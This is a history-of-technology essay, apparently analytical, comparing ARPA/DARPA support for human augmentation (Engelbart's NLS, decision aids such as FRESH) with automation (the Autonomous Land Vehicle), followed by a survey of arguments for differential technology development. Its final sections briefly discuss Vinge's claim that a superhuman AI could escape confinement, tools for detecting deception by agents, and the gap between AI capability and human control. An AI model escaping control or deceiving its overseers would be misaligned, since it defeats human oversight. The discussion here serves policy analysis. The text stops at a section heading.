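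Elizabeth Feinler, who ran the centre, replied the same day. She complained that colleagues treated her staff as a nuisance and as "system hogs" who used up the computer's time. She thought the centre could develop its own area of research, in sharing resources and finding information, if the laboratory stopped treating it as a "foster child". She still admired Engelbart's aim of letting one person build on the work of many.

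Electronic mail might have brought NLS to the rest of the network. ARC's staff took part in discussions of common mail standards, but they could not persuade laboratories that already had simpler programs to adopt their system.

### The staff experiments of 1972

Meanwhile, Engelbart was experimenting with the laboratory's organisation. He thought better tools would help a group only if its members also learned to work together differently. In January 1972 he launched the Personal and Organizational Development Activity, or PODAC. He divided the staff into four groups called PODs, mixing people of different ages, sexes, jobs and training, and required each group to meet for at least two hours a week.

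The groups talked about raising children, philosophies of life and drugs, and soon about Engelbart. Staff complained that the laboratory lacked clear roles and goals, and that he went off alone and came back with surprises. Several thought ARC was shifting from doing research to providing a service. When the groups evaluated the experiment after three months, some considered it very successful and others wanted to stop. In July Walter Bass, the chairman of the PODAC committee, wrote, "Frankly we don't know what the hell is going on."

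An outside consultant, Gus Matzorkis, reported in September that the staff had conflicting values that they largely did not acknowledge. He also thought their relationships with Engelbart dominated the laboratory more than relationships with a leader usually dominate a workplace. The PODs ended after his report.

By then some of the staff had turned to Erhard Seminars Training (EST), a commercial self-improvement course that could be harsh and humiliating. Bass took it and was enthusiastic about it, and Engelbart offered to pay half the $150 fee for anyone who wanted to go. Bardini and Friedewald think the course divided the staff into converts and resisters and contributed to the laboratory's collapse. Some people gave up research and moved to communes.

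This is the weakest part of their account. The Journal has almost nothing on what happened after people took the course, so they rely on a chapter by the computer scientist Jacques Vallée that he himself called imaginary and fictionalised. They interpret it using the philosopher René Girard's theory of how crowds find scapegoats, which he developed from cases such as medieval plagues. Vallée later stood by his story in an interview, and other former staff remembered the episode vividly, so the episode clearly upset people. But some leading researchers at Xerox's nearby laboratory took the same course, and that laboratory thrived.

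The complaints about Engelbart's leadership have better support because the staff wrote them down at the time. In November 1973 Donald Wallace, a programmer, wrote a memo comparing his colleagues to laboratory animals. Partly in Engelbart's defence, he suggested that Engelbart was keeping them confused on purpose, to create enough "creative frustration" for a breakthrough.

### Xerox PARC and the sale to Tymshare

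In 1970 and 1971, several of ARC's most experienced people left for Xerox's new Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). They included William English, who had built the mouse, and Jeff Rulifson, another of the creators of NLS. Both left before Engelbart set up the PODs, so that experiment cannot have been the reason, though his style of leadership may have been. ARC's technical contribution to the ARPANET slowed sharply in 1972. Bardini and Friedewald think PODAC may partly explain this, but the departures seem more important, because English and Rulifson had been central to the work and PODAC took only two hours of a 40-hour week. The contribution recovered in 1974 and 1975 thanks to Jon Postel and Jim White, who had arrived in 1973.

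PARC's researchers redesigned the interface they had inherited, keeping the mouse but replacing the keyset with an ordinary keyboard, a combination that made no sense to Engelbart. They wanted an interface without modes, so that the same action would have the same effect whatever the user had been doing before. PARC gave up some of the speed that NLS gave trained users to make computers easier for beginners.

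Bardini and Friedewald say that ARPA stopped funding ARC in 1974, though some accounts give the date as 1975. Both could be right, because the government's 1975 fiscal year began on 1 July 1974. If the funding ran out in 1974, ARPA made the decision under Lukasik, before Heilmeier became director. On either date, the agency probably made the decision while Licklider headed IPTO. He may have agreed with it or been unable to prevent it, but the reason cannot be that the head of the office lacked interest in augmentation.

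In 1977 the Stanford Research Institute sold the project to Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. NLS became a commercial product called Augment. It passed to the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas in the early 1980s and slowly disappeared. In the early 1990s Engelbart was still promoting his ideas from two offices lent to him by the mouse manufacturer Logitech.

### Why ARC did not survive

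Politics explains why ARC needed to show results by 1974 when it had not in 1964, but not why it failed to show them. The ARPANET faced the same Congress and the same directors, and ARPA kept paying for it because people used it. The Network Information Center should have been ARC's best protection, since it was a practical service for one of ARPA's most successful projects. Engelbart had no measurements to cite, because nobody had tested whether NLS helped people solve harder problems.

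Poor management made the laboratory a worse place to work and probably harmed its service. But even a well-run ARC would have had to persuade people to learn a complicated system when simple programs already met most of their needs. Watson's memo is the best evidence that this was the main problem. He was one of the managers responsible, so he had little reason to exaggerate how badly they had misunderstood their users.

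ARPA might have avoided the conflict by funding the information service and the research separately, on different systems. Feinler's staff could then have used whatever system suited the network, and the researchers could have changed NLS as often as they liked. But Engelbart would have lost his main route to outside users and needed another way to find out whether people who had not built NLS could benefit from it.

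The success of simpler tools hurt ARC because it gave the network's users an alternative to NLS and gave Engelbart's engineers another place, PARC, to pursue some of the same ideas. This was partly a success for augmentation as a whole, because many more people eventually used a mouse and a screen than would ever have learned NLS. But PARC's researchers were trying to make computers easy to use, which did not require a shared record of a group's reasoning or the training to use such a record.

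### Did AI and human-computer interaction take turns?

Grudin argues that AI and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, competed for money and students, so one flourished when the other declined. He says ARPA sharply cut AI funding from the mid-1970s because AI had not produced the practical benefits that time-sharing and networking had. Research on human-computer interaction then grew for almost a decade, with influential laboratories at PARC, IBM, Digital, Bell Laboratories and the University of California, San Diego.

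ARC does not fit this pattern. If money had moved from AI to human-computer interaction in the mid-1970s, Engelbart's laboratory should have been among the first to benefit, but it lost its funding at about the same time as the AI projects. Most of the growth Grudin describes took place in companies, which were spending their own money, not ARPA's savings from AI. Even if his argument about money is wrong, his argument about competition for students could be right, since companies may have found it easier to hire good people when AI was out of favour.

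His account of the 1960s has a similar weakness. He says that human-computer interaction grew slowly in AI's shadow, and cites Project MAC's budget as an example of the extraordinary support for AI. But only about a third of that budget went to AI, and much of the rest paid for interactive computing. ARPA increased its support for both fields in the 1960s and became more demanding of both in the 1970s.

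Grudin's distinction between AI and human-computer interaction helps explain why ARC lost support. He associates AI with distant goals, expensive machines and patient government sponsors, and human-computer interaction with cheaper computers that people choose to use, often without training. In these respects, ARC resembled an AI laboratory. Engelbart needed a large computer, months of training for his users and a sponsor willing to wait years for results, and by 1974 ARPA was no longer willing to wait. Companies were willing to fund simpler augmentation because they could hope to sell it.

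## Autonomous vehicles and decision aids, 1983 to 2008

ARPA added "Defense" to its name in 1972 and became DARPA. Within a decade of dropping Engelbart, it again had money for ambitious computing, and in 1983 it began Strategic Computing, a programme to build intelligent machines. The programme funded a vehicle meant to drive itself and software meant to advise fighter pilots and naval commanders. These projects ran at the same time, under the same agency directors, and relied on much of the same research, so they offer a more direct comparison of automation and augmentation than anything ARPA had funded in the 1960s, although nobody designed them for that purpose.

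### How DARPA sold the programme

Robert Kahn, the director of IPTO, believed that microchips, computers with many processors and AI were all ready for large advances, and that DARPA should develop them together. He pictured the research as a pyramid, with chips near the bottom and machine intelligence at the top, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped paying for. Kahn expected useful products to follow if DARPA built the lower layers well. Robert Cooper, who ran DARPA, thought Congress would never pay for anything so vague. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) reports that Congress insisted on concrete objectives and milestones.

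In September 1983 Kahn went into hospital for surgery, and Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just joined the agency, rewrite the plan. The new version offered the Army an Autonomous Land Vehicle, the Air Force a Pilot's Associate, and the Navy a system for managing battles. Kahn's earlier draft had proposed an autonomous submarine, but the Navy already had secret programmes in underwater navigation, so the new plan used a land vehicle instead. According to Roland and Shiman, DARPA picked these products largely to win over the services and to show off different kinds of AI. It did not pick them by asking whether machines should act alone or advise people.

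Japan had announced a large AI programme called the Fifth Generation. Cooper had visited Japan and thought its researchers were far behind, but he later admitted that he had also used the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. President Reagan signed the funding into law on 8 December 1983.

Two members of a Pentagon advisory panel had doubts. Robert Everett, who had helped design SAGE, thought the armed forces needed a better understanding of their problems more than they needed powerful computers. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360, feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved.

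While DARPA was deciding what to fund, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility objected that the work was dangerous, an argument Licklider and Engelbart had never made. Its members warned that DARPA was building "killer robots". They asked who would write the rules telling a robot tank when to fire, and how it would recognise children in its path. But they did not ask DARPA to move money from the vehicle to the decision aids. They also distrusted the Pilot's Associate and the battle-management system, because they doubted that any AI could make such fine distinctions. Their opposition did not slow the programme, and Roland and Shiman think it raised the programme's standing in the Pentagon. In 1986 DARPA added a project on "smart weapons", including an unmanned aircraft that would find and bomb targets behind enemy lines.

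### Where the money went

DARPA planned to spend $1 billion over ten years, and by Roland and Shiman's count it spent $1,000,417,775.68 between 1983 and 1993. About 60 per cent was for industry, according to the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999), whereas most of the growth in Licklider's budget had gone to universities. More than 20 of the 30 main contractors working on software or AI were established defence companies.

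The council's figures for all federal spending on AI research, in millions of dollars, show how much the programme mattered. The third row is the difference between the first two.

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal AI research, total | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| Total without Strategic Computing | 56.6 | 94.1 | 136 | 165 | 159 |
| Strategic Computing | 49 | 63 | 116 | 92 | 115 |
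| Applied research as a share of the total | 58% | 60% | 68% | 67% | 69% |

These totals probably overstate spending on AI. The $116 million for 1986 equals the allocation Roland and Shiman give for all of Strategic Computing that year, including its chips and parallel computers. The programme's AI research received only $19.8 million that year, not counting the products for the armed services. The figures also separate basic from applied research, but they don't show how much the government spent on automation and how much on augmentation.

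As in the 1960s, much of the research would have been hard to divide in any case. All three products needed expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human experts. The Pilot's Associate also needed speech recognition, and the battle-management system needed to understand typed English. Computer vision was mainly for the vehicle, but from the mid-1980s DARPA also used it in two projects to help intelligence analysts search radar images and reconnaissance photographs.

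### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The 1983 plan called for an unmanned scout that could cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, look over a target and report back. Clinton Kelly, who managed the project, asked vision researchers what they could achieve and by when, then "sort of added twenty percent" to their answers. They objected, and he settled for a schedule that they still considered too hard, although he thought it too easy.

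Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the main contract in August 1984, worth $10.6 million over three and a half years. It built a box on eight wheels, ten feet high and fourteen feet long, with a video camera on top. One program searched each picture for the edges of the road and calculated a line of points down the middle. A second compared those points with earlier ones, rejected results that looked wrong and plotted a path. A third turned the path into commands for the steering, engine and brakes. The engineers soon added a laser scanner that measured the distance to objects ahead.

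In its first demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle followed 1,016 metres of paved road in just under 18 minutes, slower than most people walk. It used its vision for 870 metres and drove the rest blind, which the rules allowed for up to a quarter of the way. DARPA said it was a hundred times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. Six months later it passed a harder test, using its vision throughout to take a sharp bend, stop at a junction, turn round and drive back.

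The engineers found vision much harder than expected. In autumn, the low sun glittered on polished pebbles in the tarmac and interfered with the camera. Shadows, patches of new asphalt and dirt tracked onto the road also caused trouble. A program that assumed flat ground failed on hills, and one that could handle hills failed on bends.

Still, the vehicle improved. In the summer of 1987 a team from Hughes, another contractor, got it to drive across open country on a route it had planned from a digital map, avoiding gullies, bushes and rocks. Roland and Shiman say no autonomous vehicle had done this before. On the road that November, it steered round plastic dustbins, reached 20 kilometres an hour and averaged 14, four more than the test required.

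The next day a panel of researchers and DARPA officials came to review the project. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, told them it was "too much demo-driven". Martin Marietta had to prepare for a public demonstration or a formal review every few months, so its engineers chose safe, existing methods that would pass the next test and had little time to try what DARPA's other contractors were inventing. Cooper had expected ambitious products to advance research, but Roland and Shiman conclude that this one held it back.

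DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and offered the vehicle to researchers as a test bed, at $3 million to $4 million a year, but few wanted it. The Army had never asked for a robot vehicle, and one officer complained that something so big, slow and white would be an easy target. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency. The first phase had cost more than $13 million. About halfway through the ten-year plan, the vehicle had reached a third of its planned top speed.

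### The Pilot's Associate

The Pilot's Associate was to give a fighter pilot some of the help a second crew member might. It would have five expert systems, for planning the mission, watching the aircraft's equipment, assessing threats, suggesting tactics and communicating with the pilot. It had to work in real time to be useful in combat. The 1983 plan estimated that just monitoring the basic flight systems could require computers a hundred times faster than those of the day.

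Unlike the Army, the Air Force wanted its product. Its own laboratory in Ohio planned most of the work, and experienced flight crews advised throughout. In February 1986 DARPA chose two teams, awarding $13.2 million to one led by Lockheed and $8.8 million to one led by McDonnell Aircraft. Both companies added their own money because they hoped to win the contract for the next fighter.

In March 1988 McDonnell's team did badly in a demonstration, but Lockheed's did so well that Carl Lizza, an Air Force captain who worked on the project, called it "the pinnacle of the program". DARPA then told the Air Force to stop experimenting and produce something ready to install in an existing aircraft with existing computers. The agency was under pressure to show that it was following a presidential commission's recommendation to develop more products for use in the field. DARPA also moved the project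 out of Strategic Computing.

Lockheed's engineers now had to make the system fast enough for a real cockpit, so they switched to a more conservative design. The final demonstration, in June 1992, was officially an "unqualified success", but Lizza thought the project had failed. He described the behaviour of the cockpit displays as "anything but intelligent or intuitive". By the end of the 1990s, no air force pilot was flying with a Pilot's Associate.

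### Naval battle management

The Navy's project had two parts, one on land and one at sea. DARPA planned five expert systems for the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, to help the staff allocate ships, compare American forces with an enemy's, simulate campaigns, and draw up plans and strategy. The first, the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH), kept track of which ships were ready and helped the staff decide which to send where.

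The developers set up FRESH in a room near the fleet's operations centre and fed it the same reports the staff received, but isolated it so that a mistake could not affect real ships. Officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. A prototype arrived in June 1986, and staff could question it in their normal working English, with a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. By 1987 FRESH could do in 90 minutes what took the staff 15 hours, and the Navy was using it routinely. Work on the other four systems started later, and one began nearly a year behind schedule.

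A tenfold saving in time is a better result than Engelbart ever had for NLS, but Roland and Shiman report no test of whether the fleet's decisions improved. The staff may have used the extra hours to compare more options, or just made the same decisions sooner.

The part at sea, the Combat Action Team, was a system on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* that looked for threats to the ships around the carrier and recommended responses. The Navy concluded from fleet exercises in May 1986 that the system was useful, and it went on a six-month tour of the western Pacific even though it could not yet keep up with events. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearances and did not want them. The Navy removed everything classified each time it sent the program back for improvement, so the researchers had to make up data and guess what the real system contained.

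Roland and Shiman judge the Pearl Harbor project the most successful of the programme's original applications. They credit its close relationship with its users, who worked with the developers from the start and helped pay for the work.

### Did the aids do better?

One of the aids clearly did better than the vehicle, and the other did not.

| | Land vehicle | Pilot's Associate | FRESH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
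| Who acted | The machine | The pilot | Headquarters staff |
| What the program worked from | Camera and laser images | Data on the aircraft and on threats | Reports on ships |
| Time to respond | Seconds or less | Seconds | Hours |
| Support from the armed service | Little | Strong | Strong |
| Outcome | Cancelled in 1988 | Finished in 1992, not adopted | In routine use by 1987 |

FRESH had a much easier job than the vehicle. People had already turned the state of each ship into a report before the program received it, while the vehicle had to identify which parts of an image were road. FRESH also had hours to produce an answer. If DARPA had asked for an autonomous machine to do an equally well-defined task, such as reordering spare parts, automation might have compared much better.

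Some of that advantage comes from augmentation itself, though. A staff officer can ignore a foolish suggestion from FRESH, but an autonomous vehicle that mistakes a shadow for the edge of the road drives off the road. An aid can therefore be useful despite mistakes that would rule out an autonomous system, provided the person using it has the time and knowledge to notice them. Staff at Pearl Harbor had both, but a pilot in combat has very little time, which may be why the Pilot's Associate gained less from having a person in charge.

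Money alone does not explain the difference. The two Pilot's Associate contracts totalled $22 million, well over the cost of the vehicle's first phase, although a separate programme of vision research also supported the vehicle. Support from users mattered, but it cannot be the whole explanation either, because the Air Force was as committed to its project as the Navy was to its own.

The Army was offered both kinds of system. It ignored the land vehicle, but in 1985 it agreed to share the cost of AirLand Battle Management, an aid that DARPA hoped would let a corps staff prepare a battle plan in two hours instead of three days. The Army set up teams to collect the expert knowledge the system needed, and one division was enthusiastic about an early prototype. The Army already had staff officers who would like to finish their plans sooner, but it had no units, tactics or budget for robot scouts.

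None of this protected the decision aids when DARPA changed its mind about AI. Federal budget cuts had already reduced funding for Strategic Computing by 1986. In 1987 the mathematician Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office. He thought AI lacked the basic ideas it needed and compared pursuing it to rowing to the moon. The office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, and Schwartz put what money he could into parallel computers. By the early 1990s a high-performance computing programme had absorbed the rest, and automation and augmentation had lost support together, as they had in the 1970s.

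Salisbury, whose account closely follows Roland and Shiman's, calls the record on AI mixed at best. DARPA never got the general-purpose expert system or vision system it wanted, but its work on speech and on understanding written English reached commercial and military users.

### DART and a famous claim

People who defend DARPA's spending on AI often cite the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which the armed forces used to plan the movement of troops and supplies for the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991. Planners could use DART to check quickly whether a transport plan was feasible and to revise it if it was not. Like FRESH, it was a decision aid that worked on lists of things to move and the means of moving them.

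According to a popular story, DART had saved enough money by 1995 to repay everything DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years. The National Research Council traces an earlier and weaker version to a 1994 report in which the American Association for Artificial Intelligence paraphrased a former DARPA director as saying that DART had "justified ARPA's entire investment in artificial-intelligence technology". The council gives no calculation to support the remark. The director may not have meant that DART saved as many dollars as DARPA had spent, since a director might say the same of any tool that helped in a war. The remark also came from someone who had run the agency, and the association represented the researchers the agency paid.

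The sum would be large. By the council's figures, DARPA spent $735 million on AI research between 1984 and 1988 alone. Even without Strategic Computing, which also funded much work outside AI, the total for those five years is about $300 million. Moving an army to the Persian Gulf cost enough that savings on that scale were possible, but a paraphrased remark is weak evidence that they happened. It is safer to say that DART was useful in a real war and that a former director thought it had been worth the money.

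### Augmented Cognition and CALO

In the early 2000s DARPA returned to augmentation more directly. Its Augmented Cognition programme aimed to build systems that would detect when a person was overloaded and adjust to help, for example by holding back less urgent messages. These systems first needed a way to measure mental effort as it happened. In an early experiment, researchers tested 20 possible measures, including brain activity, pupil size, heart rate and how hard people pressed the mouse, while volunteers played a game in which they identified aircraft approaching a warship. Eleven of the measures picked up changes in mental activity. This was a reasonable start, but a working system would also have to identify which messages could wait, and the experiment did not test that.

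A larger programme, the Personalized Assistant that Learns, ran from 2003 to 2008. Its main project was CALO, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes, led by SRI International, the renamed institute where Engelbart had built NLS. Reports usually put CALO's cost at about $150 million. It was supposed to sort a manager's email, arrange meetings and prepare documents for them, track tasks, and get better at all of these by watching its user. CALO's designers wanted the tool to do the learning, whereas Engelbart had expected people to train for months to use their tools.

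DARPA also wanted evidence that the learning worked. Evaluators compared a version of CALO that had learned from its users with one that had not, which showed how much the software had improved but not how much it helped anyone. Carnegie Mellon, which had a smaller project in the same programme, came closer to testing whether an assistant helped its users, which was never tested for NLS. Volunteers had to reorganise a conference after a crisis while dealing with a large volume of email. Some used ordinary office software, some used the assistant with its learning switched off, and some used it with the learning on. The last group did better overall. The test covered only one artificial task over a short period.

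SRI turned some of the ideas from CALO into a company, Siri, which released an iPhone app in February 2010. Apple bought the company two months later and built Siri into its phones in 2011. Siri was much less ambitious than CALO. It answered spoken requests to find a restaurant or set a reminder, but it did not learn how its user worked. Its speech recognition came from Nuance, whose technology drew on earlier DARPA-funded research at SRI. Millions of people used Siri, mostly to do small errands for them, which is closer to automation than to helping a manager think.

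### What became of the self-driving research

Carnegie Mellon was building its own vehicle, Navlab, while Martin Marietta prepared for demonstrations. Navlab was a Chevrolet van with room for computers and graduate students, and in early tests it moved at ten centimetres a second. The project had no public milestones to meet, so the researchers could try methods that might fail. DARPA kept funding them after it cancelled the Autonomous Land Vehicle. By the early 1990s a successor, built on an Army truck, had driven at up to 62 miles an hour on a highway. It used a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules. Strategic Computing had largely passed over this approach. In 1995 another Navlab steered itself for about 98 per cent of a drive across the United States, while researchers on board worked the accelerator and brakes.

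The Army also became interested in robot vehicles after the Gulf War, and it supported and partly funded DARPA's next projects. In 2004 DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and none finished. Five finished the following year, and Stanford's won. In 2007 Carnegie Mellon won a race through mock city streets with a team led by William Whittaker, whose laboratory had converted the first Navlab van two decades earlier. Google hired engineers from both universities' teams in 2009 for the project that became Waymo, which now carries paying passengers in driverless cars.

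A funder comparing the projects in 1988 would have had good reason to prefer FRESH to the land vehicle. Twenty years later, the vehicle research had led to a new industry, while the Navy's expert systems had no comparable successor. Most of the researchers whose work led to that industry were at universities, working on vehicles that DARPA had not promised to anyone.

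## Can technology be steered? The argument from 1993 to 2026

In March 1993, as Strategic Computing was ending, Vernor Vinge told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer, wondered whether people would be safer if they improved their own minds instead of building artificial ones. Licklider and Engelbart had recommended augmentation to help people solve problems, whereas Vinge considered it as a way to survive the arrival of machines smarter than people.

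### Vinge's search for a safer route

Vinge did not expect anyone to stop AI. He argued that every advance in automation brought such economic and military advantages that banning it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. He also doubted that people could confine a superhuman machine. If it thought a million times faster than its keepers, it would have years of its own time to work out how to escape. Rules strict enough to make it safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour machines without such rules.

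But people could still influence how the change began. Vinge suggested more research on what he called intelligence amplification, which covered much of what Licklider and Engelbart had wanted. His examples included software that would make a group more effective than its members, decision aids that users could guide as well as consult, and chess tournaments for teams of people and computers. He thought this route was probably easier than AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems of building a human mind. He still opposed cutting AI funding, because research in each field would often help the other.

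Vinge admitted that he had not found the "clearly safer approaches" he had hoped for. He warned that amplifying individuals could create a "rather sinister elite", and that evolution has left people inclined to treat competition as deadly. A machine designed from scratch might be kinder. These are good objections to making particular people much more powerful. They are weaker objections to tools that only help people check what an AI has done, although such tools also give some power to whoever controls them.

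### Choosing which technology comes first

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more general policy. He thought people probably could not prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but could affect how fast different technologies developed, and perhaps in what order. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others, and called this differential technological development. For example, governments could promote vaccines and sensors for detecting pathogens while delaying biological weapons. He considered research that advances attack and defence equally to be neutral for security.

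Bostrom's list of technologies worth promoting included both intelligence augmentation and superintelligence. He reasoned that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that getting it early would help them deal with other threats, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. A funder following his advice in 2002 could have divided its money between AI and augmentation much as Licklider had.

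Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development* (2022), developed the idea into advice for governments, philanthropies and companies. They recommend looking at a whole portfolio of technologies and changing their relative timing to reduce a specific risk. Three kinds of technology can help:

- safety technologies, which make a risky technology less harmful, as carbon capture does for a coal-fired power station
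- defensive technologies, which protect people from the harm, as a vaccine does
- substitute technologies, which do the same job with less risk, as a wind turbine does

An AI tool that finds dangerous mistakes in an autonomous agent's work is a safety technology. An assistant that helps a programmer do the work instead is a substitute for the agent. People often call both "augmentation", but the assistant has to compete with agents, while the safety tool becomes more useful as agents spread.

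*Differential Technology Development*, a chapter by Sandberg that draws on the same research, considers banning dangerous technologies instead. Bans have worked best when a technology needs large, visible and expensive equipment, when few people want it, and when a single authority can enforce the rules. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, and most countries banned human cloning, for which there was little demand. Bans on recreational drugs and file sharing have done much worse. The most advanced AI needs enormous data centres, which makes a ban easier to enforce, but many companies and governments badly want the technology.

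Sandberg argues that even if every important technology eventually arrives, the order can matter a great deal. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas.

Sandbrink and colleagues say that a funder needs to be able to predict a technology's effects and to speed up or delay its arrival, and they find that both are sometimes possible. DARPA's land vehicle, which looked like a failure in 1988, suggests that prediction is hard.

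### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, brought a similar idea to a wider audience with his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He thought that most technology leaves people better off, though advanced AI might well be an exception, and that centralised control often ends badly. He wanted to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he calls this d/acc, for decentralised, democratic and differential defensive acceleration. The emphasis on decentralisation distinguishes him from Bostrom, who had listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting.

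In his 2023 essay, Buterin also returned to Vinge's idea, suggesting that closer links between brains and computers might let people keep taking part in the thinking of very capable machines. Investors were more interested in defence. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Buterin, the startup incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme inspired by the essay.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive acceleration. If many groups eventually have powerful AI, some will be terrorists, and the threat of retaliation may not deter them. Defenders would therefore need an effective defence in every important field, and in some fields attack may be much easier than defence. This is a strong objection to defensive acceleration as a complete plan, but a weaker one to funding particular defences, which the paper accepts could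 prevent some of the harm.

A simple model in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) is more encouraging. It assumes that large organisations can defend with the newest technology, while small ones can attack only with technology that is T years old. If technology improves at a rate g each year, the ratio of defensive to offensive capability is proportional to (1 + g)^T, so faster science helps defenders more than attackers. With an illustrative lag of 20 years, that factor is 1.49 when technology improves by 2 per cent a year and 2.19 at 4 per cent.

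AI may shrink this advantage by giving small organisations access to newer technology. If it gave them half of what they would otherwise lack, the two factors would fall to 1.20 and 1.37. The model is also reassuring only if the danger comes from small groups with older technology, rather than from the newest AI systems or the large organisations that own them.

### The economists' version

*Power and Progress* (2023), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, presents Licklider and Engelbart as examples of a better direction for computing. Acemoglu and Johnson favor what they call machine usefulness, technology that makes workers more productive, gives them new tasks or helps them make better decisions. They contrast it with the pursuit of machine intelligence, which they think too often replaces workers and concentrates wealth. Engelbart's laboratory is good evidence that machine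 usefulness was possible. But Licklider, who also funded AI, separated the two goals less sharply than Acemoglu and Johnson do.

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson makes a similar argument in his paper "The Turing Trap". According to Reese's *How to Survive the A.I. Revolution* (2022), Brynjolfsson thinks technologists and managers put too much effort into imitating people, and that most progress has come from doing new things rather than doing old ones with less labour. The trap is a future in which AI makes a few people rich and leaves the rest without power. Brynjolfsson also blames policy, and his colleague Michael Spence says current taxes favour companies that install machines over those that hire people.

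These economists worry mainly about jobs and inequality, and their remedies would not necessarily improve oversight. A doctor who uses AI to see twice as many patients keeps her job and becomes more productive, but she may have less time to check the AI's advice.

The economists' most useful contribution to the question of steering is a model of pollution. In "The Environment and Directed Technical Change" (2012), Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous imagine researchers who can improve either a clean technology or a dirty one and choose the more profitable. A technology with a larger market attracts more research. One that is already advanced does too, because each improvement builds on more. The lagging technology's one advantage is that its products are scarcer and sell for more.

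If the two technologies are close substitutes, the larger market matters more than the higher price. Research on the dirty technology is then more profitable than research on the clean one by a factor of roughly

(A_d / A_c)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

where A_d and A_c measure how advanced the dirty and clean technologies are, α is the share of income that goes to machines, and ε measures how easily buyers can switch between the two. Suppose that α is 1/3, ε is 3 and the dirty technology is twice as advanced. Research on it is then about 2.5 times as profitable (2^(4/3)), so researchers choose it and it gets further ahead. A government can reverse this with a subsidy that makes clean research more than 2.5 times as profitable as before. Once the clean technology is ahead, the subsidy can stop. Waiting is expensive, because if the dirty technology becomes four times as advanced, the factor rises to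 about 6.3.

AI assistants and autonomous agents are probably close substitutes for many tasks, so under the model, early funding for assistants could have a lasting effect and late funding might have little. Oversight tools are more like complements to agents, since companies that use more agents need more ways to check them. If ε is below 1, the exponent is negative and research flows towards whichever technology is behind. The market might then produce oversight tools without much help, provided that the companies using agents pay for the harm their agents do. If other people bear most of the harm, companies will buy too little oversight and a funder has more reason to support it.

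Each technology in the model builds only on its own past. This leaves out an influence that mattered at ARPA, where AI and interactive computing repeatedly helped each other.

### When funding for oversight also speeds up autonomy

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that highly autonomous AI will arrive some months before people have adequate tools to oversee it. A funder spends enough to bring the tools forward by x months. The same research also helps the developers of autonomous AI, and brings autonomy forward by s times x months, where s is the spillover. The gap between them shrinks by

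x − sx = (1 − s)x

The figures below are illustrative and assume that the funder brings the tools forward by 10 months.

| Spillover (s) | Autonomy arrives earlier by | Change in the gap | Months the tools must come forward to close a 12-month gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 2 months | Shrinks by 8 months | 15 |
| 0.8 | 8 months | Shrinks by 2 months | 60 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | Widens by 2 months | Impossible |

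When s is 1, the funding leaves the gap unchanged, which is Bostrom's neutral case. When s is 1.2, a programme makes matters worse even though its tools work and arrive early.

The gap matters, but so does the time institutions have to prepare. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that AI could speed up technical research without speeding up the work of institutions, which already take years to understand and respond to a new technology. When s is 0.8, the funder gains two months on the gap, but legislators and regulators lose eight months of preparation. That loss could easily outweigh the gain. When s is 0.2, the gain is eight months and the loss is two.

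Nobody has measured s for today's oversight tools, and it probably varies widely. A better general-purpose coding assistant helps everyone who builds AI, so its spillover is likely to be high. A tool for searching an agent's records for signs of deception is more specialised, although developers could also use it to find out why their agents fail. *LLMs as a planning overhang* (2024) argues that tools that help people plan have high spillover, because agents built later can use them too and will be more dangerous from the start. The essay considers speeding up agents and slowing down the tools, so that agents arrive while there is less for them to exploit.

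Competition for researchers could push s in the other direction. Drago's 2025 essay on steering AI, *Technocalvinism*, points out that few people can advance the most capable AI, and cites a report that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and had to raise its offer by half. A funder that hires someone who would otherwise have worked on autonomous agents slows autonomy as well as speeding up oversight, so s could even be negative. This effect will weaken as AI does more of the research itself.

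The calculation also treats each technology as arriving on a single date, though both improve gradually. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates two problems that this simplification can confuse. The first is that new capabilities may appear faster than people can assess them and respond, which need not be dangerous if each change is small or existing safeguards already cover it. The second is a widening gap between the capabilities people need to control and their means of controlling them.

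### Why tools might become agents

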